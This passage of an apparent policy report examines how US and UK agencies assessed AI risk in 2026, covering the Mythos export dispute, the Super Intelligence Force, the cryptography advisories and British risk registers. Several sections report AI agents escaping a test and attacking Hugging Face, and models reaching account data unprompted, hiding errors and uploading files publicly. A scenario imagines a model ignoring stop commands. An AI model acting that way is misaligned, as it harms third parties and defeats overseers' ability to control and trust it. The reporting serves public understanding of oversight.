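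CAISI's defenders told CNN that it was the only agency properly staffed for this work and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work. CAISI had tested models for years and already had agreements with the companies. As a civilian body, it could also share its findings with outside researchers, who could check them for mistakes. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this sharing would probably end if security agencies took over. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued for CAISI on the grounds that only the government can properly test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. That argument supports at least as strongly an agency whose staff are cleared to see classified information.

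The advocates on both sides had their own interests. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI, and AI companies have reason to fear that national security officials would delay their products. The NSA is a customer. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that it wanted "access to all the models", and he described talks with developers about both the testing scheme and the agency's own need for better AI. An agency that tests a model and also hopes to use it for espionage might be slow to report a flaw that it could exploit. Transformer pointed out that Commerce has a conflict too, because its main mission is economic growth.

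Sacks objected to both camps. He and other White House advisers warned that an overzealous process could slow the release of new models, whichever agency ran it. His position comes closest of any in the dispute to a different view of the risk, because he gave more weight to the drawbacks of delay. But someone could share Cairncross's estimate of the danger and still think a month of government testing does too little to reduce it.

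Reports differ on how completely the White House shut CAISI out. Gold reports that the White House told CAISI to step back, stop communicating with the public and stay away from inter-agency meetings. The Wall Street Journal wrote in June that CAISI was still coordinating with other agencies, and Transformer reported that Chris Fall, then CAISI's head, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials in mid-June. The accounts may describe different weeks or different kinds of meeting. CAISI most likely lost its right to publish and its place in some policy discussions but kept its technical work.

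Even partly excluding CAISI affects what the government can claim to agree on, because an agency that is absent from a meeting cannot object to its conclusions. CAISI was testing models for biological as well as cyber dangers. By November, CAISI staff were being asked to answer informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

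### One company, several policies

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before Mythos. In contract talks early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to stop doing business with the company and make military suppliers do the same, and labelled it a "supply chain risk". Some defence officials said the refusal proved that the armed forces could not rely on Anthropic when they needed it.

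The label concerns a supplier's reliability, not how well the model hacks. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, therefore did not contradict the technical case against Mythos by using it, but it did undermine the department's argument in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security. An appeals court declined in April to suspend the label. Later in the year, according to Gold, another federal ruling ordered its removal, with a related case still pending.

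Commerce acted for a different reason: officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models, according to a copy of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to limit its hacking abilities. Three days later Lutnick's letter ordered the company to stop exporting both models and to stop giving foreigners access to them.

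Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The two descriptions are compatible, since naming the feared users is not the same as showing that they could get what they wanted. They do conflict on how bad the problem was:

- **Anthropic:** The government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and repair its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.
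- **The administration:** Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had then failed to take Amazon's warning seriously, officials said in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

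CAISI was the obvious body to settle this, and it had tested the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers found both the original and the improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The White House had stopped CAISI from publishing, so the public learned of this finding, which favours Anthropic, from the company's own summary.

It is also unclear how much the test influenced the decision. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI when a member asked who had done the analysis. But Transformer reports that CAISI's work had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the President. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, one part of the government approved the model and another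 blocked it within days.

Other departments had no formal chance to object. Kessler confirmed that there was no inter-agency review and said the law did not require one. State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Commerce can send a company a letter imposing a new licence requirement without their approval. An export-control expert cited by Reuters said Commerce had never before used its power under a 2018 law to control emerging technologies in this way. Other experts doubted that the law covers models that customers use over the internet.

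In his executive order of 2 June, Trump declined to create a licensing system for AI models. On 12 June, his Commerce Secretary imposed the export ban, requiring a licence for two models under a different law. Gold presents the ban first, as though the executive order had been an attempt to tidy up afterwards.

The ban also affected the NSA, which was supposed to benefit from American models. Anthropic had switched Mythos 5 off for everyone, and on 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose it, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). They may have kept an earlier version. Around the same time, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the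 NSA had been testing its own networks. The correction rules out an attack, but the model was still very dangerous if it got into most of those systems during a test.

Commerce gave way in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had pressed for this, according to Transformer. Bessent had been among the first to warn of the danger in April, but he could support lifting the controls without changing his mind about it, because banks need a model that is good at finding flaws to find their own.

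The Pentagon's feud with Anthropic does not explain everything that happened in June. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as DW reported, and OpenAI had no such feud.

### Disagreement about the danger or about who is in charge

The dispute over CAISI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would both have continued even if everyone involved had accepted the same estimate of what the models could do. Cairncross and CAISI's defenders could read identical test results and still disagree about who should run the next test and who should see the results. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how the military uses a model. A more capable model would have made both sides in each dispute care more about winning.

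The export ban is different because it did involve a disagreement about the danger, though mainly between the government and Anthropic. Commerce would have had little reason to act if it had accepted Anthropic's description of the workaround, and Anthropic could hardly have called the order a misunderstanding if it had accepted Commerce's. The signs of a similar split within the government are CAISI's reported view of the safeguards and the reported approval of Fable 5 before its release. Both reports come from Anthropic or a person close to it.

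The agencies could still differ widely on severity without outsiders knowing. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August to agree on a threshold at which a model's hacking becomes dangerous enough to need special treatment. That threshold would be the government's closest thing to a joint judgement of how much danger is too much. However, the test behind it is classified, and later in August Kosiba did not confirm that the voluntary scheme was fully running.

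## Has the Super Intelligence Force produced a shared US assessment?

The Super Intelligence Force could write a joint US assessment of AI risk, but it had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump created the Force, a task force on federal AI policy, in October 2026, and its report is due in February 2027. In its first two months, it chose which dangers to study and pressed AI companies to adopt safety controls. It is known to have publicly endorsed only one judgement of risk, which concerned encryption and came from other agencies.

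### From the Hugging Face attack to the accord

Trump created the Force after a summer in which AI agents got into computer systems they were not supposed to touch. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sputnik's *Trump Announces Formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its development of new models in August and then disclosed six more incidents, in which its models tried to reach account data on their own, hid errors and uploaded files to the public internet. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with reason to dwell on American failures, but it cites OpenAI's own disclosures for these incidents.

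Officials concluded that companies needed better internal controls and could adopt them voluntarily, not that the government should approve dangerous models before release or that companies should pause training them. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which also develops AI models, signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to have outside auditors assess the safety of their systems and to meet regularly to set good practice, according to NDTV.

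The method resembles the one that listed companies use for their accounts, in which managers set internal rules, an outside auditor checks them and a committee of the board reviews the result. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Force, knows that method well, having headed the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. On 3 December members of the Force met the six companies and set dates for the first steps, which CNA listed from a White House statement:

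- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor the "alignment" of models in critical areas and to ensure that the models do not access other systems "in unexpected ways". This wording describes the Hugging Face attack quite closely and is a clearer account of loss of control than anything in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which treated control mainly as a subject for research. The controls attribute loss of control to the model's own conduct, hold the company responsible and use an audit as the remedy.

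An audit may be a weak remedy because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules far more easily than whether those rules would have stopped the July attack. A company can also legally withdraw from a voluntary accord.

### Who leads the Force

Trump announced the Force on social media on 4 October and named four leaders, according to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). They are Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

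In a post reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), Trump told the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He also wanted it to protect Americans' interests and to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI companies. He did not mention any specific danger.

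The choice of leaders matters because three of the four run or represent bodies with quite different priorities. In their public documents, the intelligence agencies have stressed competition with China, the Pentagon has worried about adopting AI too slowly, and the Federal Trade Commission has focused on harm to consumers. Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury know most about the other dangers but are not represented among the leaders. Their officials may still attend meetings or send papers to the force, which will decide what to recommend.

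The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day clock, according to Gold's Semafor article *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. By then the Force should have examined AI's risks and opportunities and recommended what role the federal government should play in regulating it, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

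Four months is a reasonable time by the standard of National Intelligence Estimates. But the agencies that write those estimates try to keep assessing threats separate from choosing policy, while the Force has to do both in one report. Officials therefore have a reason to argue for whichever estimate of the danger supports the level of regulation they want.

### The advisers' report on risk

At the same meeting the Force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that draws mostly on people outside government. It is to evaluate AI risk in three areas:

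1. cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
2. biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning uses of AI that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
3. model control and accountability.

The first two were already on the list that both Biden and Trump had used. The third is loss of control, back on the list under another name. Trump's executive order in June provided only for a test of hacking ability, so the list is now broader.

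"Control" could mean several things here, however. To a safety researcher, it means that people can stop a system that acts against their wishes. To an auditor, it means a company's internal checks, and the word "accountability" beside it supports that reading. To an export official, it might mean deciding who gets access to a model. The four leaders could all approve the phrase while having different dangers in mind, and the advisers' answer will depend heavily on which meaning the advisers choose. If they choose the auditor's, they might study company procedures thoroughly without ever estimating how likely an AI system is to escape human direction.

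The council's members do not speak for the agencies, and neither did the RAND team in 2024. Outside advisers have no agency budget to defend and can be more candid than a committee of departments. But they can't tell the President whether the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies agree about biological weapons unless someone asks both. The Force could solve this by sending the draft to each agency and publishing the replies.

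The Force also took up some dangers that the advisers' report did not cover. It planned a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection, with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission among its members, according to NDTV. It also promised procedures for AI companies to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) Most of these words suggest an outsider attacking a model. The procedures could cover attacks carried out by a model, as happened with OpenAI's agents, only if companies read "hacks" or "other issues" broadly.

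No new laws or rules came up at the meeting, according to the White House account. Clayton told CNBC that the Force had set out how to put the accord into practice and stay in touch with the companies. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force was concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. The Force is therefore carrying out remedies before its advisers have reported on the risks. That is defensible when agents have already broken into other companies' systems, since basic controls would be useful on almost any estimate of the danger. But the Force has not published a rule for what the government would do if control required a company to delay a model while Chinese developers caught up, though Trump's instructions favour keeping the lead.

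### The Justice Department's separate task force

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force without waiting for a common assessment. Its leaders signed the memorandum establishing the task force on 13 October, two days before the Force adopted its charter, and announced it on 5 November. The law firm Bracewell's analysis, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), describes the memorandum in some detail.

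It identifies three groups that might misuse AI: foreign states and the hackers they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The department's task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend which to pursue first, and write guidance on prosecutions. It is also the department's main point of contact with the Force.

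All three groups consist of people or organisations that a court can punish, because those are the targets prosecutors can pursue. The Justice Department therefore frames AI risk as misuse. A company whose agents escaped might still fall within that frame if the company had broken a law, but the department would then be looking for the company's offence and would be less interested in why the agents ignored their limits.

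The department also wants to protect AI companies from regulation. Its task force absorbed an earlier one, created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. The combined task force will advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Bracewell pointed out that it could also slow investigations, because it can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges.

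### One name for different dangers

The Justice Department wrote "super intelligence" because the President had told it to use the term. According to Bracewell, Trump announced on 29 September, the day of the accord, that the government would replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Sputnik describes the instruction as an executive order to agencies.

In 2016 the White House science council used "superintelligence" roughly as researchers do, for a future AI far more capable than people. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the government now applies the word to existing systems, and that some experts consider the term "more aspirational than accurate".

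Agencies adopted the term "super intelligence" within weeks. The NSA lists a Super Intelligence Security Center on its website, apparently its AI Security Center under a new name. Commerce's testing center, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This shared vocabulary is not evidence that the agencies agree on the threat.

The agencies still use "super intelligence" to refer to different dangers. For the Justice Department, it is American technology that criminals and foreign states might misuse. In the accord, it is a system that might enter other computers unexpectedly, so its maker has to monitor it. For the agencies that protect encryption, it is a system good enough at mathematics to find flaws in codes. The agencies' officials adopted the term because they were instructed to, so their use of it is not evidence of what they believe.

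The change also makes a difference of opinion harder to express. Suppose an analyst thinks that today's models are manageable but that an AI far more capable than people might escape control. She would once have written that artificial intelligence was manageable and superintelligence was not. Under the new rule, both are called "super intelligence", so she needs another term for the system she fears. A minister or senator who reads that "super intelligence poses catastrophic risk" cannot tell from the phrase whether it refers to a chatbot or to a machine that nobody has built.

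### What the government said about encryption

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued something close to a shared assessment of AI's threat to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, websites and official secrets from being read or forged. AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography in use. The agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

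The officials made this judgement "in consultation with" the technology companies. They did not name the discoveries, the companies or the affected systems, and they published no evidence. They also gave no confidence level and used none of the probability terms that American intelligence analysts use. Agencies have no duty to use those terms in a press statement, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether the officials thought a serious break within a year was remote or merely unlikely.

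The NSA issued a more worrying statement the same day. It called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. It urged the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand a future quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the accompanying guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites.

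NIST, which sets the standards for civilian cryptography, did not sign either statement. It issued its own a day later, and Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this statement appeared to discuss a different discovery. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but harmless to cryptography in use. After assessing that research, NIST expressed confidence in the new standards, but its statement did not appear to address the private disclosures.

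| Statement | Subject | Judgement | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alone, 2 December | Private discoveries, together with quantum computing | A significant threat to sensitive information | Speed up the move on national security systems at once |
| National cyber director, NSA and CISA, 2 December | Private discoveries | No immediate and widespread threat | Government and industry should upgrade quickly |
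| NIST, 3 December | Anthropic's published research | Confidence in the post-quantum standards | Speed up the move, starting with high-risk systems |

News outlets differed on whether the agencies disagreed. ITPro wrote that the NSA disagreed with the rest of the government, and The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* referred to conflicting statements by officials. But the NSA signed both statements issued on 2 December, and they can both be true. The three agencies denied that the threat is "immediate and widespread", but it could still be immediate and narrow, or widespread and some years away. Steve Povolny, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the two statements were "answering different questions". An adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them once it can break the encryption, so a secret that must last twenty years is already at risk even if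 nobody can decrypt it now. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already collecting such data.

The agencies therefore agreed on what to do and probably on the basic facts, but they stressed different levels of danger for different readers. A bank that read only the joint statement might have planned an orderly upgrade, while a military contractor that read the NSA's statement would have started upgrading that week.

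Outsiders tried to work out what the agencies had not disclosed. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him much the same about one such curve, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. These accounts do not establish how serious the discovery is, but if Valsorda is right, "some cryptography currently in use" would include a method that protects much of the internet.

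When members of the Force met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the two sides "reiterated the government's assessment" on cryptography, according to CNA. Their endorsement adds little to the evidence, since the agencies had already consulted AI companies in reaching the judgement, and neither the national cyber director nor the head of CISA is one of the Force's four named leaders. But the companies do not seem to have played the matter down. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined other technology firms in urging everyone to upgrade "as soon as possible", and Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal".

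### Coordination and independence

There is a good case for putting one official in charge of collecting what the government knows. In April the NSA had access to Mythos while CISA did not. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended that the White House make ODNI the central point for information on AI risk. ODNI would gather classified intelligence on threats, CAISI would contribute what it learned from companies and outside evaluations, and ODNI would pass the combined picture to CISA and other defenders. Someone would then at least notice when two agencies held incompatible views.

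With Clayton in charge of the Force, the administration has adopted part of this idea. But the think tank's plan depends on two sources of information, and one of them has become less independent. CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report published on 8 November. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department. An informal request leaves little record, so outsiders would struggle to learn whether the White House had asked for a test, delayed one or changed the wording of a result.

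The request may have been harmless. The centre is small and has been excluded from meetings before, so it might welcome direct contact with the President's advisers, who would learn of an alarming test result sooner. But the request is more worrying because officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. If that instruction still applies, the White House can see the centre's findings but outside researchers cannot check them.

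Suppose the centre finds that a new American model often ignores commands to stop. The White House office that receives the result works for a President who has rejected more regulation, arguing that it would hold the country back against China. Officials there might pass the finding to Clayton unchanged, or they might keep asking for more tests until after the model's release. Outsiders could not tell which had happened, because no result would be published in either case. Trump has also repeatedly stated his own preference, which is one of the conditions that Janis thought encouraged groupthink.

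Soghoian has a similar concern about cryptography. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may have reasons to keep a flaw secret. Nobody outside the agency knows whether it had already found the weaknesses that the companies reported. He argues that people from outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to keep such flaws secret, because the whole economy suffers if they remain. The argument applies to AI risk more generally when an intelligence chief leads the assessment, even if he is scrupulous, because secrecy rules will prevent others from seeing much of the evidence he receives.

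Agencies can coordinate and still make independent judgements. Clayton could ask each agency for its own estimate before the Force meets, as the organisers of a Delphi survey do, and publish the estimates beside the common text in February. The intelligence agencies he oversees already have a procedure for recording dissents. He could keep secret details of a weapon or a broken code in a classified annex and still tell the public how many agencies expected a serious loss of control and how likely each thought it was.

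## How does the UK's national risk process treat AI?

The US government has commissioned one broad comparison of AI with other disasters, a RAND study that gave no estimate for AI. The UK government compares national risks routinely. Its classified National Security Risk Assessment scores the most serious dangers to the country on common scales, and since 2008 it has published a National Risk Register for emergency planners and businesses. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, from pandemics to heatwaves, but does not include AI, which the government treats as a long-running pressure that makes other risks worse and does not score.

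### How officials score a risk

According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk has an owner, the department with day-to-day responsibility for the subject. The owner writes a scenario with experts' help, then estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

The scenario has to be a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of the event after officials exclude highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. They must be using "highly unlikely" loosely, because on the register's own scale the phrase covers chances of 5 to 25 percent, and the pandemic scenario falls in that range.

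The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) describes two ways of estimating likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, officials use data and models to estimate the chance that the scenario occurs at least once in five years. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and the estimate covers only two years because such threats change faster.

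The UK government scores the harm each risk could cause on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and combines the results into one impact score. It scores likelihood separately, so a risk can have a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. The table gives the likelihood scale and two of the measures that go into the impact score.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
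|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities and government, each with an independent chair, then review the owning department's assessment. They look for weak evidence and inconsistent impact scores. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) presents this as a safeguard against groupthink. The panels only advise, and the department stays responsible for the assessment. The published register marks the uncertainty around a score but, unlike an American intelligence estimate with its dissents, does not name any department that disagreed with the score.

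A risk's score can change a great deal when officials learn more about it, even if the danger itself hasn't changed. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) placed a failure of the water supply in the lowest row for impact. A year later officials moved it to the highest, because further analysis had shown much worse effects on essential services than they expected. Until someone does that kind of analysis for an AI accident, neither a low score nor the current lack of one would be good evidence that the danger is small.

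### The two estimates on the register's scale

The two departments in the earlier example, which put the chance of a £1 trillion AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and 4 percent, could both write "remote chance". On the register's scale, the first would rate the catastrophe's likelihood 1 and the second would rate it 3, and both would rate its impact 5. A minister looking at the register's chart would see two points in the same row, two columns apart, and could ask why they differ.

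Each column represents a likelihood about five times that of the one before, so a gap of two columns suggests a ratio of about 25. The true ratio here is 40, so the estimate is close enough for most purposes and far better than one based on the words.

The scoring still hides large differences at the extremes. Every chance below 0.2 percent scores 1, so two departments that estimated 0.1 percent and 0.0001 percent would appear to agree, although one estimate is a thousand times the other. At the top of the impact scale, a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 20 million would both score 5 for deaths. The register's "catastrophic" category therefore begins far below the mass deaths or social breakdown that the word means elsewhere in this reference, and officials cannot use the score to separate an existential risk from a severe industrial accident.

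A risk's likelihood score also depends on the period assessed. Officials would use two years if they classed an AI disaster as an attack and five if they classed it as an accident. If the disaster had a 1.5 percent chance of happening each year, its chance would be about 3 percent over two years, which scores 3, and about 7 percent over five years, which scores 4. A department that feared misuse and one that feared loss of control could therefore give the same yearly danger different scores. The rules do not clearly cover an AI agent that attacks a hospital's computers without being told to.

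### AI in the registers since 2023

In 2022 the government decided to remove "chronic" risks from the assessment, so the question of how to score AI has not come up in public. Chronic risks gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, while acute risks are separate events, such as a flood or a bombing, that call for an emergency response. The 2023 register was the first edition based directly on the classified assessment. It described AI, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, as a chronic risk that officials would study separately.

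The short description contained two examples. AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, or reduce Britain's economic competitiveness "if handled improperly". The second is a danger of using AI badly or too little. Officials repeated both examples word for word in the UK government's 2025 register. By then the government had founded an institute to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but officials had not added the institute's concerns to the passage.

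The UK government published a fuller account in July 2025, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office wrote with the Government Office for Science, the chief scientific adviser's office. It covers 26 risks, from biodiversity loss to fraud, and includes a four-page chapter on AI. The chapter focuses on frontier models and describes biased decisions, poisoned training data, fraud, child abuse images, lost jobs and a shrinking tax base. A chart of connections with other risks adds that frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon or carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks.

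The drafters did not score chronic risks for probability and impact, arguing that these risks are too systemic and long-lasting for such estimates to work well. Instead, they held workshops about possible futures and mapped how one risk might affect another. The chapter contains no scenario in which an AI system acts outside human direction. The closest passage is a remark in the definition that AI may advance faster than safety measures.

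In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say yes or no. In his answer, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and to a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He said the DSIT register covers the full range of AI risks to the country, including loss of control.

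The department's register appears to be an internal document, so outsiders cannot see how likely or severe the department thinks loss of control would be, or whether it uses the same scales as the Cabinet Office. But Jarvis's answer establishes that officials in the British government have written down scenarios for losing control of AI. On the first of the four tests, the two registers list different risks. Jarvis presented this as a division of labour, which is fair if the Cabinet Office and DSIT compare their results, but he did not say that they do.

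The 2026 register, published on 14 July, gave AI more attention. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, including cyberattacks on water supplies, data infrastructure and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global computer outage of July 2024. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Officials explained in their guide to the edition that AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and let less skilled people carry them out. They also said that every risk owner must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in or worsen the acute risk it is responsible for.

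### What the chronic label does to AI's priority

The rule about chronic risks lets some AI dangers affect the scores. If the owner of the biological attack scenario concludes that AI models make attackers more capable, it can raise the scenario's likelihood score. The same applies to cyberattacks, because the register already includes both kinds of attack, and AI could make either worse.

Loss of control has no such event. A department could try to include it under a power cut or a telecommunications failure, but its estimate would then be combined into a score that mostly reflects storms, faulty equipment and human attackers. No department has to say publicly how likely the AI cause is, so ministers who read only the register cannot compare loss of control with other risks.

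An unscored risk is also left off the list of the most significant dangers in the UK government's 2026 guide, which officials based on likelihood and impact. It lacks the planning material that an acute risk gets, such as a worst-case scenario and a description of what responders would need. The Cabinet Office reports that the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials are to rehearse their response to hybrid attacks on the United Kingdom, which mix methods such as sabotage and hacking. Defence Online calls this the largest home defence exercise in decades. Officials could rehearse an AI emergency without scoring the risk first, but the register doesn't require them to hold such an exercise.

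Chronic risks can still be serious, though. Antimicrobial resistance is on the same list and, by the government's estimate, kills 7,600 people in the United Kingdom each year. Governments usually deal with chronic risks through laws, research and regulation, which are also the most promising remedies for dangerous AI. An emergency response begins after the harm has started, which would be late if people could no longer stop the AI system.

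Officials have another good argument for leaving AI out. They plan for common consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, whatever the cause. A hospital needs a generator whether a storm, a spy or an AI agent has cut the power. This argument is convincing for the first hours of an emergency but weaker after that. Unlike a storm, which passes, an AI system with access to the network might interfere with the repairs, and responders might have to work without computers they normally trust. Writing a scenario for AI would at least help officials identify such differences.

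Infrequent updates are also a problem. Officials can now revise their assessments of acute risks whenever the evidence changes, but the Chronic Risks Analysis is a snapshot. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, promised a new one only "before the end of this Parliament", which could be as late as 2029. Yet the analysis itself states that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months.

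A place on the register would not guarantee good preparation for AI risks, because a single AI scenario could be too narrow. Pandemics were on the register for years before COVID-19, but the planning scenario assumed an illness like influenza. Officials have since broadened it to cover all five ways a disease can spread.

### What other British bodies have said

The Government Office for Science considered the most serious AI dangers in 2023, two years before it helped write the Chronic Risks Analysis. That year it produced the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025) and a set of scenarios for 2030, to help policymakers test their plans. In one scenario, capable but unpredictable models become widely available and cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In another, AI falls short of expectations and progress slows.

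The office discussed extinction, and TechRound quoted its statement that many experts thought a threat to humanity had a "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". The office also thought there was too little evidence to rule out such a threat from a very capable, badly controlled system. "Very low likelihood" is not one of the official British probability terms, and on the register's scale it could mean a score of 1, 2 or 3.

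The Chronic Risks Analysis cites the 2023 paper in its AI chapter, but only as evidence that AI systems can pass exams and make images. It may omit the paper's discussion of loss of control because the danger seemed remote, or because a sudden escape did not seem like a chronic risk. If the second reason is correct, neither document covers the danger. It is too sudden for an analysis of slow pressures, and officials keep it out of the register because they classify AI as a whole as a chronic risk.

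The Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in June 2026. In the foreword to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), it observed that AI had already transformed software development and cybersecurity, and warned that how the wider change would unfold was still highly uncertain. The five new scenarios range from slower progress than expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Such scenarios are used to test how policies would hold up under different conditions. They are not forecasts, and the office stresses that they are not government policy.

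British security officials took a view closer to the register's in another 2023 paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* (2025). They judged that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, which is almost exactly the reasoning behind the chronic label. That judgement only covered the period to 2025, which has now passed, but the label is still in use.

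The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that protects British networks, has made firmer predictions. In January 2024 it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. In a second assessment, in May 2025, it expected a widening gap up to 2027 between organisations that could keep up with AI-assisted attackers and those that could not. It considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 because skilled people would still be needed.

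The centre used the official probability terms, in which "unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, so its judgements can be checked. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks much like the event the centre thought unlikely, though one such case does not show that a 30 percent estimate was wrong. More importantly, the centre was asking what states and criminals would do with AI, and no state or criminal had told the agents to attack anyone.

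### The AI Security Institute

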